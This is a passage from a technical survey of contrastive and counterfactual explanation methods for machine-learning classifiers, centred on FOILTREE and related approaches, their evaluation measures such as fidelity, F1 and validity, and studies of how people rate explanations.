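*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, the method most like FOILTREE. LORE also trains a decision tree on points near the case, but it generates them with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm makes variants of the case, keeps the ones that best meet a goal, and combines and randomly alters those to produce the next generation. LORE runs it twice for ten generations, once selecting for similar cases with the same output and once for similar cases with a different output. The tree trains on equal numbers of both, so it is much less likely than a foil tree to run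 short of examples of the foil.

LORE returns a rule for the fact and a set of counterfactual rules. In Guidotti and colleagues' example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks to borrow 10,000. Under the factual rule, the model denies the loan because the applicant is at most 25, has no job and wants more than 5,000. Under one counterfactual rule, the model would grant the loan if the applicant were over 25 and borrowed at most 5,000. Under another, it would grant the loan if the applicant worked as a clerk and owned a car.

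LORE selects the counterfactual rules with the fewest conditions that the case fails. This is a better measure than FOILTREE's default of counting nodes. When LORE gives several rules, the applicant can choose between different ways to get approved.

Guidotti and colleagues require each LORE rule to be consistent with the local tree, not with the model itself, so LORE's explanations need the same check as FOILTREE's. The genetic algorithm needs new calls to the model in every generation, and they assume that the number of calls is unlimited. They also restrict LORE to models with two outputs, so a bank whose model's outputs are approve, refer and refuse would first have to merge two of them.

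### Models that are already decision trees

If the model is itself a decision tree, it needs no surrogate. *Desiderata for Interpretability* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed reading counterfactuals directly off such a model. Suppose the loan tree with leaves A to E were the bank's actual model. An applicant with an income of 36, debts of 12 and 2 years of employment would fall into leaf D, and the bank would certainly approve the loan. The bank would also approve everyone who reached leaf A, so the mixed sample there would no longer matter.

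Sokol and Flach point out that the quality of these explanations doesn't depend on how deep or wide the tree is. An applicant's path through a large tree might have 20 conditions, yet changing one feature might be enough to reach a leaf that predicts approval.

Stepin, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generation and Evaluation of Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Trees*, give one counterfactual for each class the model did not choose. If several leaves have the same label, their program ranks them by how much their paths differ from the path to the input's own leaf. It represents each path as a row of 0s and 1s, with one position for every condition in the tree, and counts the positions that differ. The loan tree has eight conditions, counting both results of each test. The path to leaf B, where the applicant falls, differs from the path to leaf A in two positions (0.25) and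 from the path to leaf D in five (0.625), so the program would choose A. Like FOILTREE's default, this ranking ignores which conditions the applicant already meets.

The program also replaces numbers with words. If a feature runs from 10 to 50 and "low" means up to 30, the program describes the condition "at most 20" as "low", because the condition overlaps most with that range. The result is easier to read but can mislead. Someone with a value of 25 would think they met the condition when they don't.

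FOILTREE can explain models with any number of classes. Stepin and colleagues criticise both FOILTREE and LORE for handling only binary classification, but this is true only of LORE.

### Explanations with a proof

A bank can test a foil tree's explanation on only a limited number of altered applications, while a formal method covers all of them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction when all other features stay fixed, meaning that no smaller part of the set is enough. In its example, a model predicts that someone will read a short article. If the article were long and nothing else changed, the model would predict that they would skip it, so the explanation is the article's length.

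For the bank that scores applicants by income + 2 × years employed − debt, the referred applicant has three such explanations: income, debt and years employed. Changing any one of them enough would get her the loan. The proof covers every possible value, but the explanation names only the features, so she would still have to find out that her debts must fall to 4.

This definition has the same weakness as pertinent negatives when there are more than two classes, because any other output counts as a change. In the toy arthropod classifier, changing any one feature of a bee makes the program return "Unknown". The bee therefore has five single-feature explanations, but none answers "Why Bee rather than Fly?", because that answer must include both the stinger and the wings.

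*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) includes the foil in its starting question, "Why P but not Q?", and compares the causes it computes for P and Q. It also looks for the explanation with the fewest elements, which is stricter than minimality. For example, if changing income and debt together would alter a decision, and so would changing years employed alone, both sets can be minimal, but only the second is the smallest. The paper's program works on models written as logical formulas.

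Proofs require the complete model in a form that a solver can handle. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that proving a property of a neural network over a whole set of inputs is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every network, although verification programs have improved rapidly. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), formal explanation began with work by logicians and gave meaningful results for neural networks only after researchers limited it to inputs close to the one being explained.

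Verification takes a lot of computation, so it matters which foil it is applied to. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, give the example of a network that correctly recognises a stop sign. Earlier formal methods tend to analyse the boundary between "stop" and the class the network comes closest to confusing with it. Here that class is "no passing", which would be a minor error. An engineer would rather know how close the network is to the more serious error of reading the sign as a 60 km/h limit.

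Their method, ViTaX, lets the user name that foil. It ranks the input features by how strongly they affect the choice between fact and foil, then looks for the longest run of top-ranked features that can all change by a set amount without the foil overtaking the fact. In an example with 16 features, it might find that the first 8 are too many, the first 4 are safe, and 5 is the most it can prove. For each group it calculates bounds on the network's scores, and the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the fact is above the highest possible score for the foil.

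The result is an "even if" statement, known as a semifactual, which doesn't show how to reach the foil. For the referred loan applicant, it would be that the bank would not approve the loan even if her debts changed by up to $7,000. That would have exposed the error in the explanation from leaf A, according to which debts of 5 would be enough. But the guarantee covers only the named foil, so the output can still change to something else. If her debts rose by $7,000, her score would be 13 and the bank would refuse her outright instead of referring her. Likewise, Wang and colleagues' core condition allows the altered stop sign to be read as "no passing".

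### Knowledge bases

Some systems use logic to draw conclusions from a knowledge base, which holds general rules and facts about individuals. For such systems, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) define contrastive explanations in *Can You Tell the Difference?* that answer questions of the form "Why is Alice in this class, but Bob isn't?"

In their example, an employer interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. Leading a group or having funding counts as being qualified. Alice has a journal article, leads a group and has funding. Bob, a postdoc, has published only at a conference. If the two decisions are explained separately, Alice got an interview because she has a journal article and leads a group, while Bob would have got one if his paper were in a journal and he had funding. Both explanations are correct, but one mentions leading a group and the other mentions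 funding, so they don't match. A contrastive explanation uses the same pattern for both people. Each has a publication, but only Alice's is in a journal and only Alice has funding.

The explanation therefore has a part that fact and foil share and a part that only the fact satisfies. It can also list conflicts. For example, if leading a group is the only way to qualify and postdocs can't lead groups, Bob would need to lead a group. That contradicts his being a postdoc, which the explanation lists as a conflict.

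Koopmann and colleagues prefer explanations with a small difference, few conflicts and a large shared part, but one explanation can't always have all three. The shared part can prevent a misleading explanation. In another of their examples, Alice, who is a professor and a nominee, gets a job offer, while Bob, who is qualified but not a nominee, does not. Listing only the recorded facts suggests that Bob needed to be a professor. Once the software infers that professors are qualified, it can report that both people are qualified and Bob lacked only the nomination.

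Every such explanation follows logically from the knowledge base. A computer can check in polynomial time that no part of the difference is superfluous if the logic is simple, but this check can take exponential time in the more expressive logics that Koopmann and colleagues studied.

These questions compare two individuals, like Lipton's question about Smith and Jones, and FOILTREE doesn't answer them. Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanations*, also cover questions about two classes for one individual, such as why the system classes Bob as a theorist rather than an AI expert. They formalize Lipton's difference condition by comparing the reasons for the fact with what the foil would have needed. For Bob, the difference is that he publishes in mathematics, which the knowledge base lists as a theoretical topic, and not in machine learning, which it lists as an AI topic.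 Their explanations can cite general rules as well as facts about individuals. They start from one set of reasons for the fact instead of searching for the smallest difference overall, partly because that search can take a lot of computation.

### Why this word and not that one?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more probable. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these scores in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* to investigate why a model wrote a wrong token rather than a right one.

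They start from the difference

Δ = logit of the wrong token − logit of the right token,

and work backwards through the network, dividing this difference among the internal states of each layer until they reach the input. Each input token ends up with a positive number if it favoured the wrong token and a negative one if it favoured the right one. An input that raised both logits by 2 would add nothing to the difference, so whatever the two tokens have in common drops out.

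In one case, a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, and it did in a larger model from the same family but not in the smallest one.

Choosing the foil is harder for a language model than for a classifier, because the vocabulary is huge and an answer can go wrong in many ways. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which an answer went wrong. They accepted a foil only if substituting it corrected the answer and the model had rated the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable as the foil. Only about 196 of 926 failures met these requirements, and the share ranged from 17% for tasks using software tools to 41% for mathematics problems.

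For most of the accepted failures in following instructions, using tools and writing code, the scores on the input tokens showed a recognisable pattern, most often too little weight on a relevant word. A substantial share of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. On average, masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to stop the model preferring the wrong token. This is good evidence that the scores identify inputs that matter, but any single explanation could still be wrong. The method needs the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it when developers keep those states private. Tan and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

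Naming a foil also does not fully specify the question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help explain why the model chose "noir" next, but the model wrote them itself, so they don't explain what in the user's prompt led to the answer. Anyone reporting attribution scores should therefore state which question the scores are meant to answer.

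### Foil trees for a secret model

Organisations that train a model together on sensitive records may agree that none of them will see it, because a trained model can reveal its training data. They can't use the original FOILTREE, which needs the model's outputs. A 2022 version solves this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing individually.

Suppose three parties need to store the label 1, for "foil", without any of them knowing it. The software picks a random line that equals 1 at x = 0, such as 1 + 4x, and gives each party one of its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 5, 9 and 13. Any two parties could work out the line together, but one alone can't. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single value gives no hint. For a second point with the label 0, the line might be 2x and the values 2, 4 and 6. If each party adds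 its own two values, the totals of 7, 13 and 19 lie on the line 1 + 6x. This line equals 1 at x = 0, which is the number of foil points, so the parties can count them without seeing any labels.

To grow the tree, the parties compute the average and variance of each feature in the training data, reveal only those figures, and use them to generate artificial points near the user's case. Everyone can see these points, but their labels stay divided into pieces among the parties. At each node, the parties use their pieces to calculate the impurity of every possible split, then compare the results without revealing them. A hidden row of 0s and 1s records which points have reached each branch.

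The parties learn the user's data, the fact, the foil, the shape of the tree and the positions of the fact-leaf and foil-leaf. Only the user learns which features and thresholds make up the explanation. The user also receives an artificial point from the foil-leaf that the model labels as the foil. The parties don't learn which point it is, because that would reveal one of the model's outputs. This assumes that the parties follow the procedure, however curious they are.

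This version also drops conditions that the user already meets, while the original description doesn't make clear whether FOILTREE does. Its explanations are no more faithful to the model than FOILTREE's, and secrecy makes them slower to produce. The whole procedure took less than half a minute with three parties, a small neural network, the iris data and 50 artificial points. A bank's data would take longer, because the running time depends heavily on the number of possible splits and iris flowers have only four features. Using 100 or 150 artificial points didn't consistently make the tree agree better with the network. Drawing the points too close to the case sometimes left the tree without a foil class.

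*Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations for Federated AI* (Berning, Dunning and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in which each party holds different features of the same cases. Its method finds the closest case in the combined data that has a different label, without using a tree. It combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and can handle thousands of cases.

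### Adding a real example

In *Tribe or Not?* (2021), Ahn, Yan and colleagues built foil trees into TribalGram, a visual tool for studying how groups differ. They demonstrated it on 3,100 tweets about gun policy from users labelled Red (conservative) or Blue (liberal). If someone asks why the model classed a tweet as Red rather than Blue, TribalGram gives the usual foil-tree conditions and adds a real tweet from the nearest Blue leaf.

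A leaf can contain many tweets, so TribalGram picks the correctly classified one that is closest to the tweet in question by Gower distance. This measure is useful for data that mix numbers and categories. It divides each numerical difference by the feature's range, counts a difference in category as 1, and averages the results. If two loan applicants' debts differ by 4 on a range of 40 and they have different occupations, their distance is (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55.

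TribalGram also lets the user ask why one tweet is Red while another is Blue, which FOILTREE can't answer. Its tree is the model that classifies the tweets, so the tree's conditions can't misrepresent the model. A real example shows that the foil-leaf isn't just a product of odd sampled points, but the example may differ from the case being explained in ways the conditions don't mention. It may also be somebody's private data. This isn't a problem with public tweets but would be with loan applications, which is why the 2022 version uses artificial points.

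### How the methods compare

| Method | Can the user choose the foil? | Access needed | Form of the output | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOILTREE | yes | outputs | conditions from one foil-leaf | none without a check on the model |
| Pertinent negatives | no | scores and gradients | a small addition to the case | the addition changes the output |
| LORE | only two outputs, so no choice to make | outputs, with many queries | a factual rule and counterfactual rules | the rules match the local tree |
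| Counterfactuals from a tree model | yes | the tree itself | conditions for another leaf | exact |
| Formal contrastive explanations | not in the 2020 definition; yes in the 2025 one | the whole model as logic | a minimal set of features or causes | proof |
| ViTaX | yes | the neural network | features that can change without producing the foil | proof, for the named foil only |
| Knowledge-base explanations | yes | all rules and facts | what fact and foil share, and how they differ | follows by logic |
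| Contrastive attribution | yes, one token | internal states | a score for each input token | none |
| Secret-model foil trees | yes | outputs, in split form | conditions and an artificial example | secrecy if the parties follow the procedure |
| TribalGram | yes | the tree itself | conditions and a real example | the model classified the example correctly |

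## Measuring quality by computation

Running one altered case through the model shows whether one explanation works. To judge a whole method, researchers average scores over many cases, and software can calculate these scores without anyone reading an explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues used four measures when they tested FOILTREE in 2018:

- **Mean length** is the average number of conditions in an explanation.
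- **Accuracy** is how well the foil tree's labels match the true classes of cases held back for testing.
- **Fidelity** is how well the tree's labels match the black-box model's outputs for those cases.
- **Time** is the average number of seconds it takes to explain one case.

The FOILTREE evaluation uses length as a proxy for how easy an explanation is to understand. Ideally, the mean length is well below the number of features but at least 1, because an explanation of length 0 gives no reason. However, a method that found nothing for half the cases and gave two conditions for the rest would have a mean length of 1, so researchers should also report the share of cases that got an explanation.

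Accuracy is an odd measure for a method that explains a model, because a tree that corrected the model's mistakes would gain accuracy but lose fidelity. Of the two measures, only fidelity helps show whether an explanation is right.

### F1 scores

Accuracy and fidelity are both F1 scores, which differ from the percentage of matching labels. Suppose a bank's model approves 10 of 100 test applicants, and "approve" is the foil. The foil tree correctly labels 8 of the 10 "approve" (true positives, TP), misses the other 2 (false negatives, FN), and wrongly labels 1 other applicant "approve" (a false positive, FP). It agrees with the model on 97 of the 100 applicants, but its F1 score is only

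F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 16 / (16 + 1 + 2) = 0.84.

The formula leaves out the 89 applicants that both the tree and the model labelled "not approve". This makes F1 a better choice than percentage agreement when the foil is rare. A tree that never labelled anyone "approve" would agree with the model 90% of the time, but it would have no foil-leaf and its F1 score would be 0.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "not approve" were the positive class, the same tree would score 178/181, or 0.98. Van der Waa and colleagues don't say whether they scored only the foil class or averaged over both classes, so it is hard to tell how many mistakes their scores represent.

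### The 2018 results

The test used three public data sets: 150 iris flowers of three species, a set of patients tested for diabetes, and 297 patients examined for heart disease. Van der Waa and colleagues trained four types of model on each.

| Data | Model | Model's F1 | Mean length | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | random forest | 0.93 | 1.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Iris | logistic regression | 0.93 | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
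| Iris | support vector machine | 0.93 | 1.37 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Iris | neural network | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | random forest | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | support vector machine | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Diabetes | neural network | 1.00 | 1.66 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | random forest | 0.94 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
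| Heart disease | logistic regression | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Heart disease | support vector machine | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Heart disease | neural network | 1.00 | 1.56 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On average, explanations had 1.33 conditions, accuracy was 0.92 and fidelity was 0.93. An explanation took about 24 milliseconds.

Robeer's thesis reports similar figures: 94% fidelity, 88% accuracy and 60 milliseconds per explanation. It also reports a mean length of 1.19 for contrastive explanations, compared with 5.37 for non-contrastive ones. This comparison is fairer than the 2018 paper's, which compares the length of an explanation with the total number of features.

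Some of the difference may still come from the software listing conditions on the same feature separately in the longer explanations. In a sample run of Robeer's package, the non-contrastive explanation had seven conditions and the contrastive one had one. But two of the seven concerned age and two concerned the same blood measurement, so merging each pair would have left five. If the thesis's figure of 5.37 is based on unmerged conditions, it is too high.

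The perfect scores of all four diabetes models are hard to believe. According to *diabetes* (Sigillito, 2014), the OpenML description of the data, an early program was trained on 576 of the patients and tested on the other 192. It recognised 76% of the patients with diabetes and 76% of those without. About 35% of the patients in the data have diabetes, so this corresponds to an F1 score of roughly 0.69. The best of several simple classifiers listed on the page is wrong about 24% of the time.

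Van der Waa and colleagues describe the diabetes data as having 769 data points and nine features. Sigillito lists 768 patients and eight features, plus a label that records whether the patient has diabetes. The ninth "feature" may therefore be the label, left among the inputs by mistake, and the extra data point may be the file's header row. A model given the label as an input only has to copy it, which would explain the perfect scores. A single test on the label would also be enough to separate the two classes, which would explain why the explanations for three of the four models have almost exactly one condition.

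This is only an inference, and it doesn't explain why fidelity for those three models was 0.94. A tree that tested the label should agree perfectly with a model that copies it. Another possible cause is that the researchers scored the models on their training data. A random forest could then score perfectly by memorising that data, but logistic regression has only a single straight boundary, which almost certainly couldn't separate these patients perfectly.

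Three of the four heart-disease models also score 1.00. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports a best score of only 0.85 among several classifiers tried on heart-disease data from the same public collection, also with 13 features. Van der Waa and colleagues give the correct number of features for the heart-disease data, so there is no similar clue to what went wrong.

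A perfect model also makes one of the four measures redundant. If the model's outputs are always the true classes, accuracy and fidelity compare the tree with the same labels and must be equal, as they are in all seven rows where the model scores 1.00. The other five rows have a mean length of 1.49, a mean accuracy of 0.90 and a mean fidelity of 0.92. The main results therefore don't depend on the suspicious rows, but four of the remaining five come from the iris data, which are small and easy to classify. If the researchers held back a fifth of the flowers for testing, the test set would contain about ten of the foil species, and missing one would lower F1 from 1.00 to 0.95.

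### Why high fidelity doesn't make an explanation valid

Fidelity is measured over the whole tree, so it can be high even when the one foil-leaf used in an explanation matches the model poorly. Suppose a foil tree labels 300 of 1,000 test applicants "approve", and 10 of those 300 are in a small leaf. The model rejects 4 of those 10 but gives everyone else the same label as the tree. The tree's fidelity is 592/596, or 0.99, but the model rejects 40% of the applicants in the small leaf.

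When Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE, they avoided this problem by calculating fidelity separately for the points covered by the factual rule and for those covered by the counterfactual rules, as well as for the whole tree. They also checked whether the tree gave the right label to the case being explained and to an altered case built from a counterfactual rule.

Fidelity was noticeably lower for the points covered by the factual rule than for all the points that trained the tree. On a set of German credit records, it was 0.920 compared with 0.988, and the tree gave the wrong label to the case being explained 7.5% of the time. On records of criminal defendants, it was 0.937 compared with 0.992, and the tree mislabelled the case 5.8% of the time. FOILTREE's tests included no such breakdown.

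High fidelity can even be a sign of trouble. *ReasonX* (2026) introduces a program that derives explanations from decision trees by treating their conditions as linear constraints. In one test, it used local trees to explain 100 cases from each of several data sets:

| Data | Fidelity of the local trees | Cases with a contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Credit Approval | 0.991 | 80% |
| South German Credit | 0.952 | 65% |
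| Adult Income | 0.946 | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.874 | 100% |

The trees with the lowest fidelity gave a rule for every case, while trees with a fidelity of 0.952 gave none for about a third. *ReasonX* attributes the missing rules to samples drawn so close to the case that they don't cross the model's decision boundary. A tree can easily imitate the model on such a sample, because nearly every point has the same label. Narrow samples can also leave FOILTREE without a foil-leaf, so a fidelity score is of little use without the share of cases explained.

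White and d'Avila Garcez define fidelity differently, by distance to the model's decision boundary. By this measure, leaf A's limit on debt and leaf D's limit on income are each off by $1,000 for the referred loan applicant, so the applicant can see how much margin to allow. D passed the earlier check and A failed only because the check used an income of 36 and debts of exactly 5.

### The standard measures for counterfactuals

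Counterfactual explanation researchers have settled on several further measures, all designed for a single altered case. A rule such as "debt at most 5" covers many cases, so the measures must be adapted for it. Below, x is the original case, x′ is the altered one, and i indexes the features.

| Measure | For an altered case | For a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | share of altered cases for which model(x′) = foil | share of points covered by the rule that the model labels as the foil |
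| Sparsity | number of features with xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ | number of features on which the case fails the rule |
| Proximity | Σ \|xᵢ − x′ᵢ\| | distance from the case to the nearest point the rule covers |
| Plausibility | log p(x′), where p is the estimated density of the data | share of the points covered that are realistic, or number of real cases covered |
| Stability | features changed in both of two explanations ÷ features changed in either | the same ratio for the features in two rules, plus the difference in thresholds |

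Papers define these measures differently. Sokol and colleagues, for example, describe validity as reaching the desired class, but their formula only requires the output to change, which isn't enough when there are more than two classes.

The definition of stability is also unsettled. Sokol and colleagues use the word for agreement between similar cases rather than between repeated runs on the same case. The ratio in the table can measure either. It is 0 if one run changes only debt and another changes only income, and 0.5 if one changes only debt and the other changes both.

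#### Distance and the number of changes

The referred loan applicant has an income of 28, debts of 12 and 2 years of employment, which leaves her 8 points short of approval. Each of these altered applications makes up exactly that difference:

| Altered application | Features changed | Sum of changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt 4 | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Income 36 | 1 | 8 | 8.0 |
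| Income 32, debt 8 | 2 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Years employed 6 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

Among the three options that involve only money, splitting the change between income and debt gives the shortest straight-line distance, changing only one of them is sparser, and the sum of changes is the same for all three. None of these measures shows which option the applicant would find easiest. Four more years of employment is closest because the calculation treats a year as equal to $1,000, and rescaling the features would change the ranking.

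The nearest point in a rule's leaf can also be misleading. Leaf D starts just above an income of 35, about 7 away from the applicant's, but the model doesn't approve her until 36. Proximity should therefore be the distance to the nearest point that lies in the leaf and that the model labels as the foil. Otherwise, a tree scores better when its threshold is too close to the case.

#### Validity over a whole region

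*ReasonX* estimates a rule's validity by drawing 10,000 points evenly from the region the rule covers, running the model on each, and reporting the share with the desired output. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) uses the same kind of measure for counterfactual rules and calls it precision. This measure is much more informative than a tree-wide fidelity score, but the result depends on which points are included.

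Because the loan model's formula is known, the exact shares are easy to work out. In each row below, years employed stay at 2:

| Points drawn from | Share the model approves |
|---|---|
| Leaf A, income fixed at 28, debt from 0 to 5 | 80% |
| Leaf A, income from 0 to 35, debt from 0 to 5 | 24% |
| Leaf D, income from 35 to 45, debt from 0 to 20 | 80% |
| Leaf D, income from 35 to 60, debt from 0 to 20 | 92% |
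| Leaf D, income from 35 to 100, debt from 0 to 20 | 97% |

The precision of leaf A is 80% for this applicant and 24% for the leaf as a whole. She needs the first figure, while an auditor who wants to reuse the rule for other applicants needs the second. Even 80% may be too optimistic for her, because people who are paying off debt tend to stop exactly at the limit of 5, where the model doesn't approve her.

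Leaf D has no upper limit on income, so someone has to choose one before sampling. A higher limit adds applicants with high incomes whom the model would approve anyway, and precision rises from 80% to 97% without changing the rule or the model. *ReasonX* requires such limits on numerical features and a single fixed value for each categorical one, because uniform sampling over mixed features is computationally intractable. It also warns that uniform sampling ignores the relationships between features, so the measured precision may differ from the precision among real applicants.

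#### Plausibility of a region

A large leaf usually contains both realistic and absurd points, so a single density value doesn't describe it well. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) uses a simpler check. It counts a tree's "phantom branches", which are paths that no case in the test data follows. If the foil-leaf is at the end of one, an applicant who follows the explanation would join a group with no known members.

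The check needs enough real data, because a small test set may lack rare but possible kinds of applicant. It is also easy to pass, because a leaf needs only one real case, even if the rest of the leaf is unrealistic. Still, the check requires no model of the data's density and would suit foil trees well.

### Choosing among hundreds of measures

The review *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025) found 362 publications that introduced a computed measure for explanations or a variant of one, and sorted these measures into 41 groups according to seven goals. An explanation should be concise, match human expectations and reflect the model's reasoning. The explanation method should explain every case, give similar explanations for similar cases, give the same explanation when repeated, and run efficiently.

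FOILTREE's original test covers three of these goals: length measures conciseness, fidelity measures agreement with the model, and time measures efficiency. Its other measure, accuracy, matches none of the seven. It doesn't measure whether the foil-leaves are realistic, whether similar cases get similar explanations, or whether repeated runs agree. It reports missing explanations only in a remark.

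The review also shows how a foil tree's validity can go unmeasured. For surrogates, it lists agreement with the model's outputs as a measure. For counterfactuals and other examples, it lists whether the model gives an altered case the stated output. A foil tree is a surrogate, but people read its explanations as claims about what would change the output. Someone who looked up only the measures for surrogates would therefore miss validity, which is more important here. Dembinsky and colleagues note that explanation types overlap and that measures often transfer between them, although researchers rarely apply a measure beyond the type it was designed for.

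Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several complementary measures and comparing their results with those of a random or naive method. They consider faithfulness to the model the most important goal if in doubt, but they found 18 groups of measures for it and no agreement on which is best.

They also warn that a measure can stop being informative once a method optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. FOILTREE chooses the nearest foil-leaf to keep explanations short, so a low mean length mostly confirms that the software works as designed. Its fidelity scores are more informative in this respect because they come from cases the researchers held back.

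### How counterfactual methods score

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods under the same conditions, using 18 data sets and shared models. Earlier studies used different data splits, models and definitions, so their rankings were hard to compare. FOILTREE and LORE are not among the 14, but the results show trade-offs between the measures.

No method was best on every measure. CADEX found altered cases very close to the originals, but they were often unlike real data. DiCE changed the fewest features, also with some loss of realism. PPCEF almost always reached the desired output and produced realistic cases, though they were farther from the originals than CADEX's. Running times ranged from less than a second to more than 470 seconds.

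PPCEF's high score for realism is an example of Goodhart's law. The method uses a normalizing flow, a type of neural network, to estimate how probable an altered case is, and the benchmark scores realism with the same type of network. Two people also worked on both PPCEF and the benchmark. A different measure of realism would be a fairer test, although these overlaps don't make the result wrong.

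Some methods that look for rules covering many people did much worse on validity. AReS, which seeks rules for an entire data set, reached the desired output for only 17% of cases on the Adult Income data. T-CREx, which gives rules for groups, produced close and realistic changes when it worked but had very low success rates. GLANCE, another group method, was almost always valid, so group methods don't necessarily fail. Foil trees should do better than AReS and T-CREx because they fit a new rule around each case, but their rules also cover whole regions.

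The benchmark doesn't test how well methods handle a choice of foil. When a dataset had more than two classes, Furman and colleagues used only one selected pair. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the other classes that an altered case might fall into by mistake. A benchmark for contrastive explanations would have to keep all the classes and vary the foil.

### Do the scores match people's ratings?

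A method can score well on all these measures and still produce explanations that people dislike. Liedeker and colleagues at Bielefeld University tested whether the measures predict people's ratings. They trained models to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They then generated counterfactuals by moving each case towards a typical member of the target class.

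The method produced a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the mushroom and heart-disease cases and for about half of the obesity cases. From the valid ones, the researchers selected 85 explanations that varied widely in their scores: 30 about mushrooms, 30 about obesity and 25 about heart disease. Because participants saw only valid counterfactuals, the study can't show how much validity matters to people.

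The analysis included 167 people recruited online. For each of 12 explanations, they rated whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. Answers to the five questions were closely related, so Liedeker and colleagues also averaged them into a single quality score.

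They compared the ratings with seven computed measures. Two were sparsity and proximity, and the other five were:

- **Closeness:** the average distance from the altered case to its five nearest neighbours in the training data.
- **Diversity:** how unrelated the changed features are to one another.
- **Oracle score:** the probability that the explained model gives the target class, multiplied by the probability that a second model gives it. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72.
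- **Trust score:** the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class. If these are 6 and 2, the score is 3.
- **Completeness:** how much of the importance of the model's top five features, as calculated by SHAP, belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score had a statistically significant correlation with overall quality, at 0.31. That accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six correlations were smaller than 0.1 in size.

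These figures are low partly because opposite results cancel out. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). No correlations were significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

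That interpretation depends on the direction of the rating scale. On the scale, 1 means "Definitely Yes" and 4 means "Definitely No", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the numbers before calculating the correlations. If the researchers didn't reverse them, a higher number means a worse rating, and every preference is the opposite. People would then have preferred more changes for mushrooms, and explanations with high trust scores would have been less popular. Either way, the relationship varies from one data set to another.

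Combining the measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five types of predictive model, and on average each type predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean. In the example they describe in most detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the best combination used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. That figure is probably too high, since it was the best of 127 attempts on 25 explanations. Using more than three or four measures made the predictions worse.

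The study was too small to rule out moderate relationships. Within each data set, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value was at least about 0.5. The pooled set of 85 had the same chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3, but pooling mixes data sets whose correlations run in different directions. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a measure can stand in for ratings only if it correlates strongly with them, and the study was large enough to detect a strong correlation.

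Two other features of the study would make correlations smaller. Individual participants often disagreed, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable, so part of the variation was noise that no measure could predict. The explanations also all came from one method, and their average quality scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on a four-point scale, so a measure that could distinguish a terrible explanation from a good one might still fail to rank these 85 similar ones.

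The participants rated altered cases instead of rules, so the results don't apply directly to foil trees. But the results weaken the assumption behind FOILTREE's first measure, that shorter explanations are easier to understand, because the number of changed features had almost no overall correlation with people's ratings. Van der Waa and colleagues also offer no evidence from users that 1.33 conditions is better than three.

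## Testing the explanations on people

Computed measures can show whether an explanation is right about the model, but not whether it helps anyone. Van der Waa and colleagues used only computed measures when they introduced FOILTREE in 2018, so the evidence on people comes from Robeer's thesis and from studies of similar explanations. These studies measured several different outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
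|---|---|
| Preference | ask people which explanation they like best |
| Felt understanding | ask people how well they understand the system |
| Ability to predict the system | give people new cases and ask what the system will do |
| Quality of decisions | count the correct decisions people make with the system's help |
| Overreliance | count how often people follow the system's advice when it is wrong |
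| Learning | take the system away and count correct decisions |

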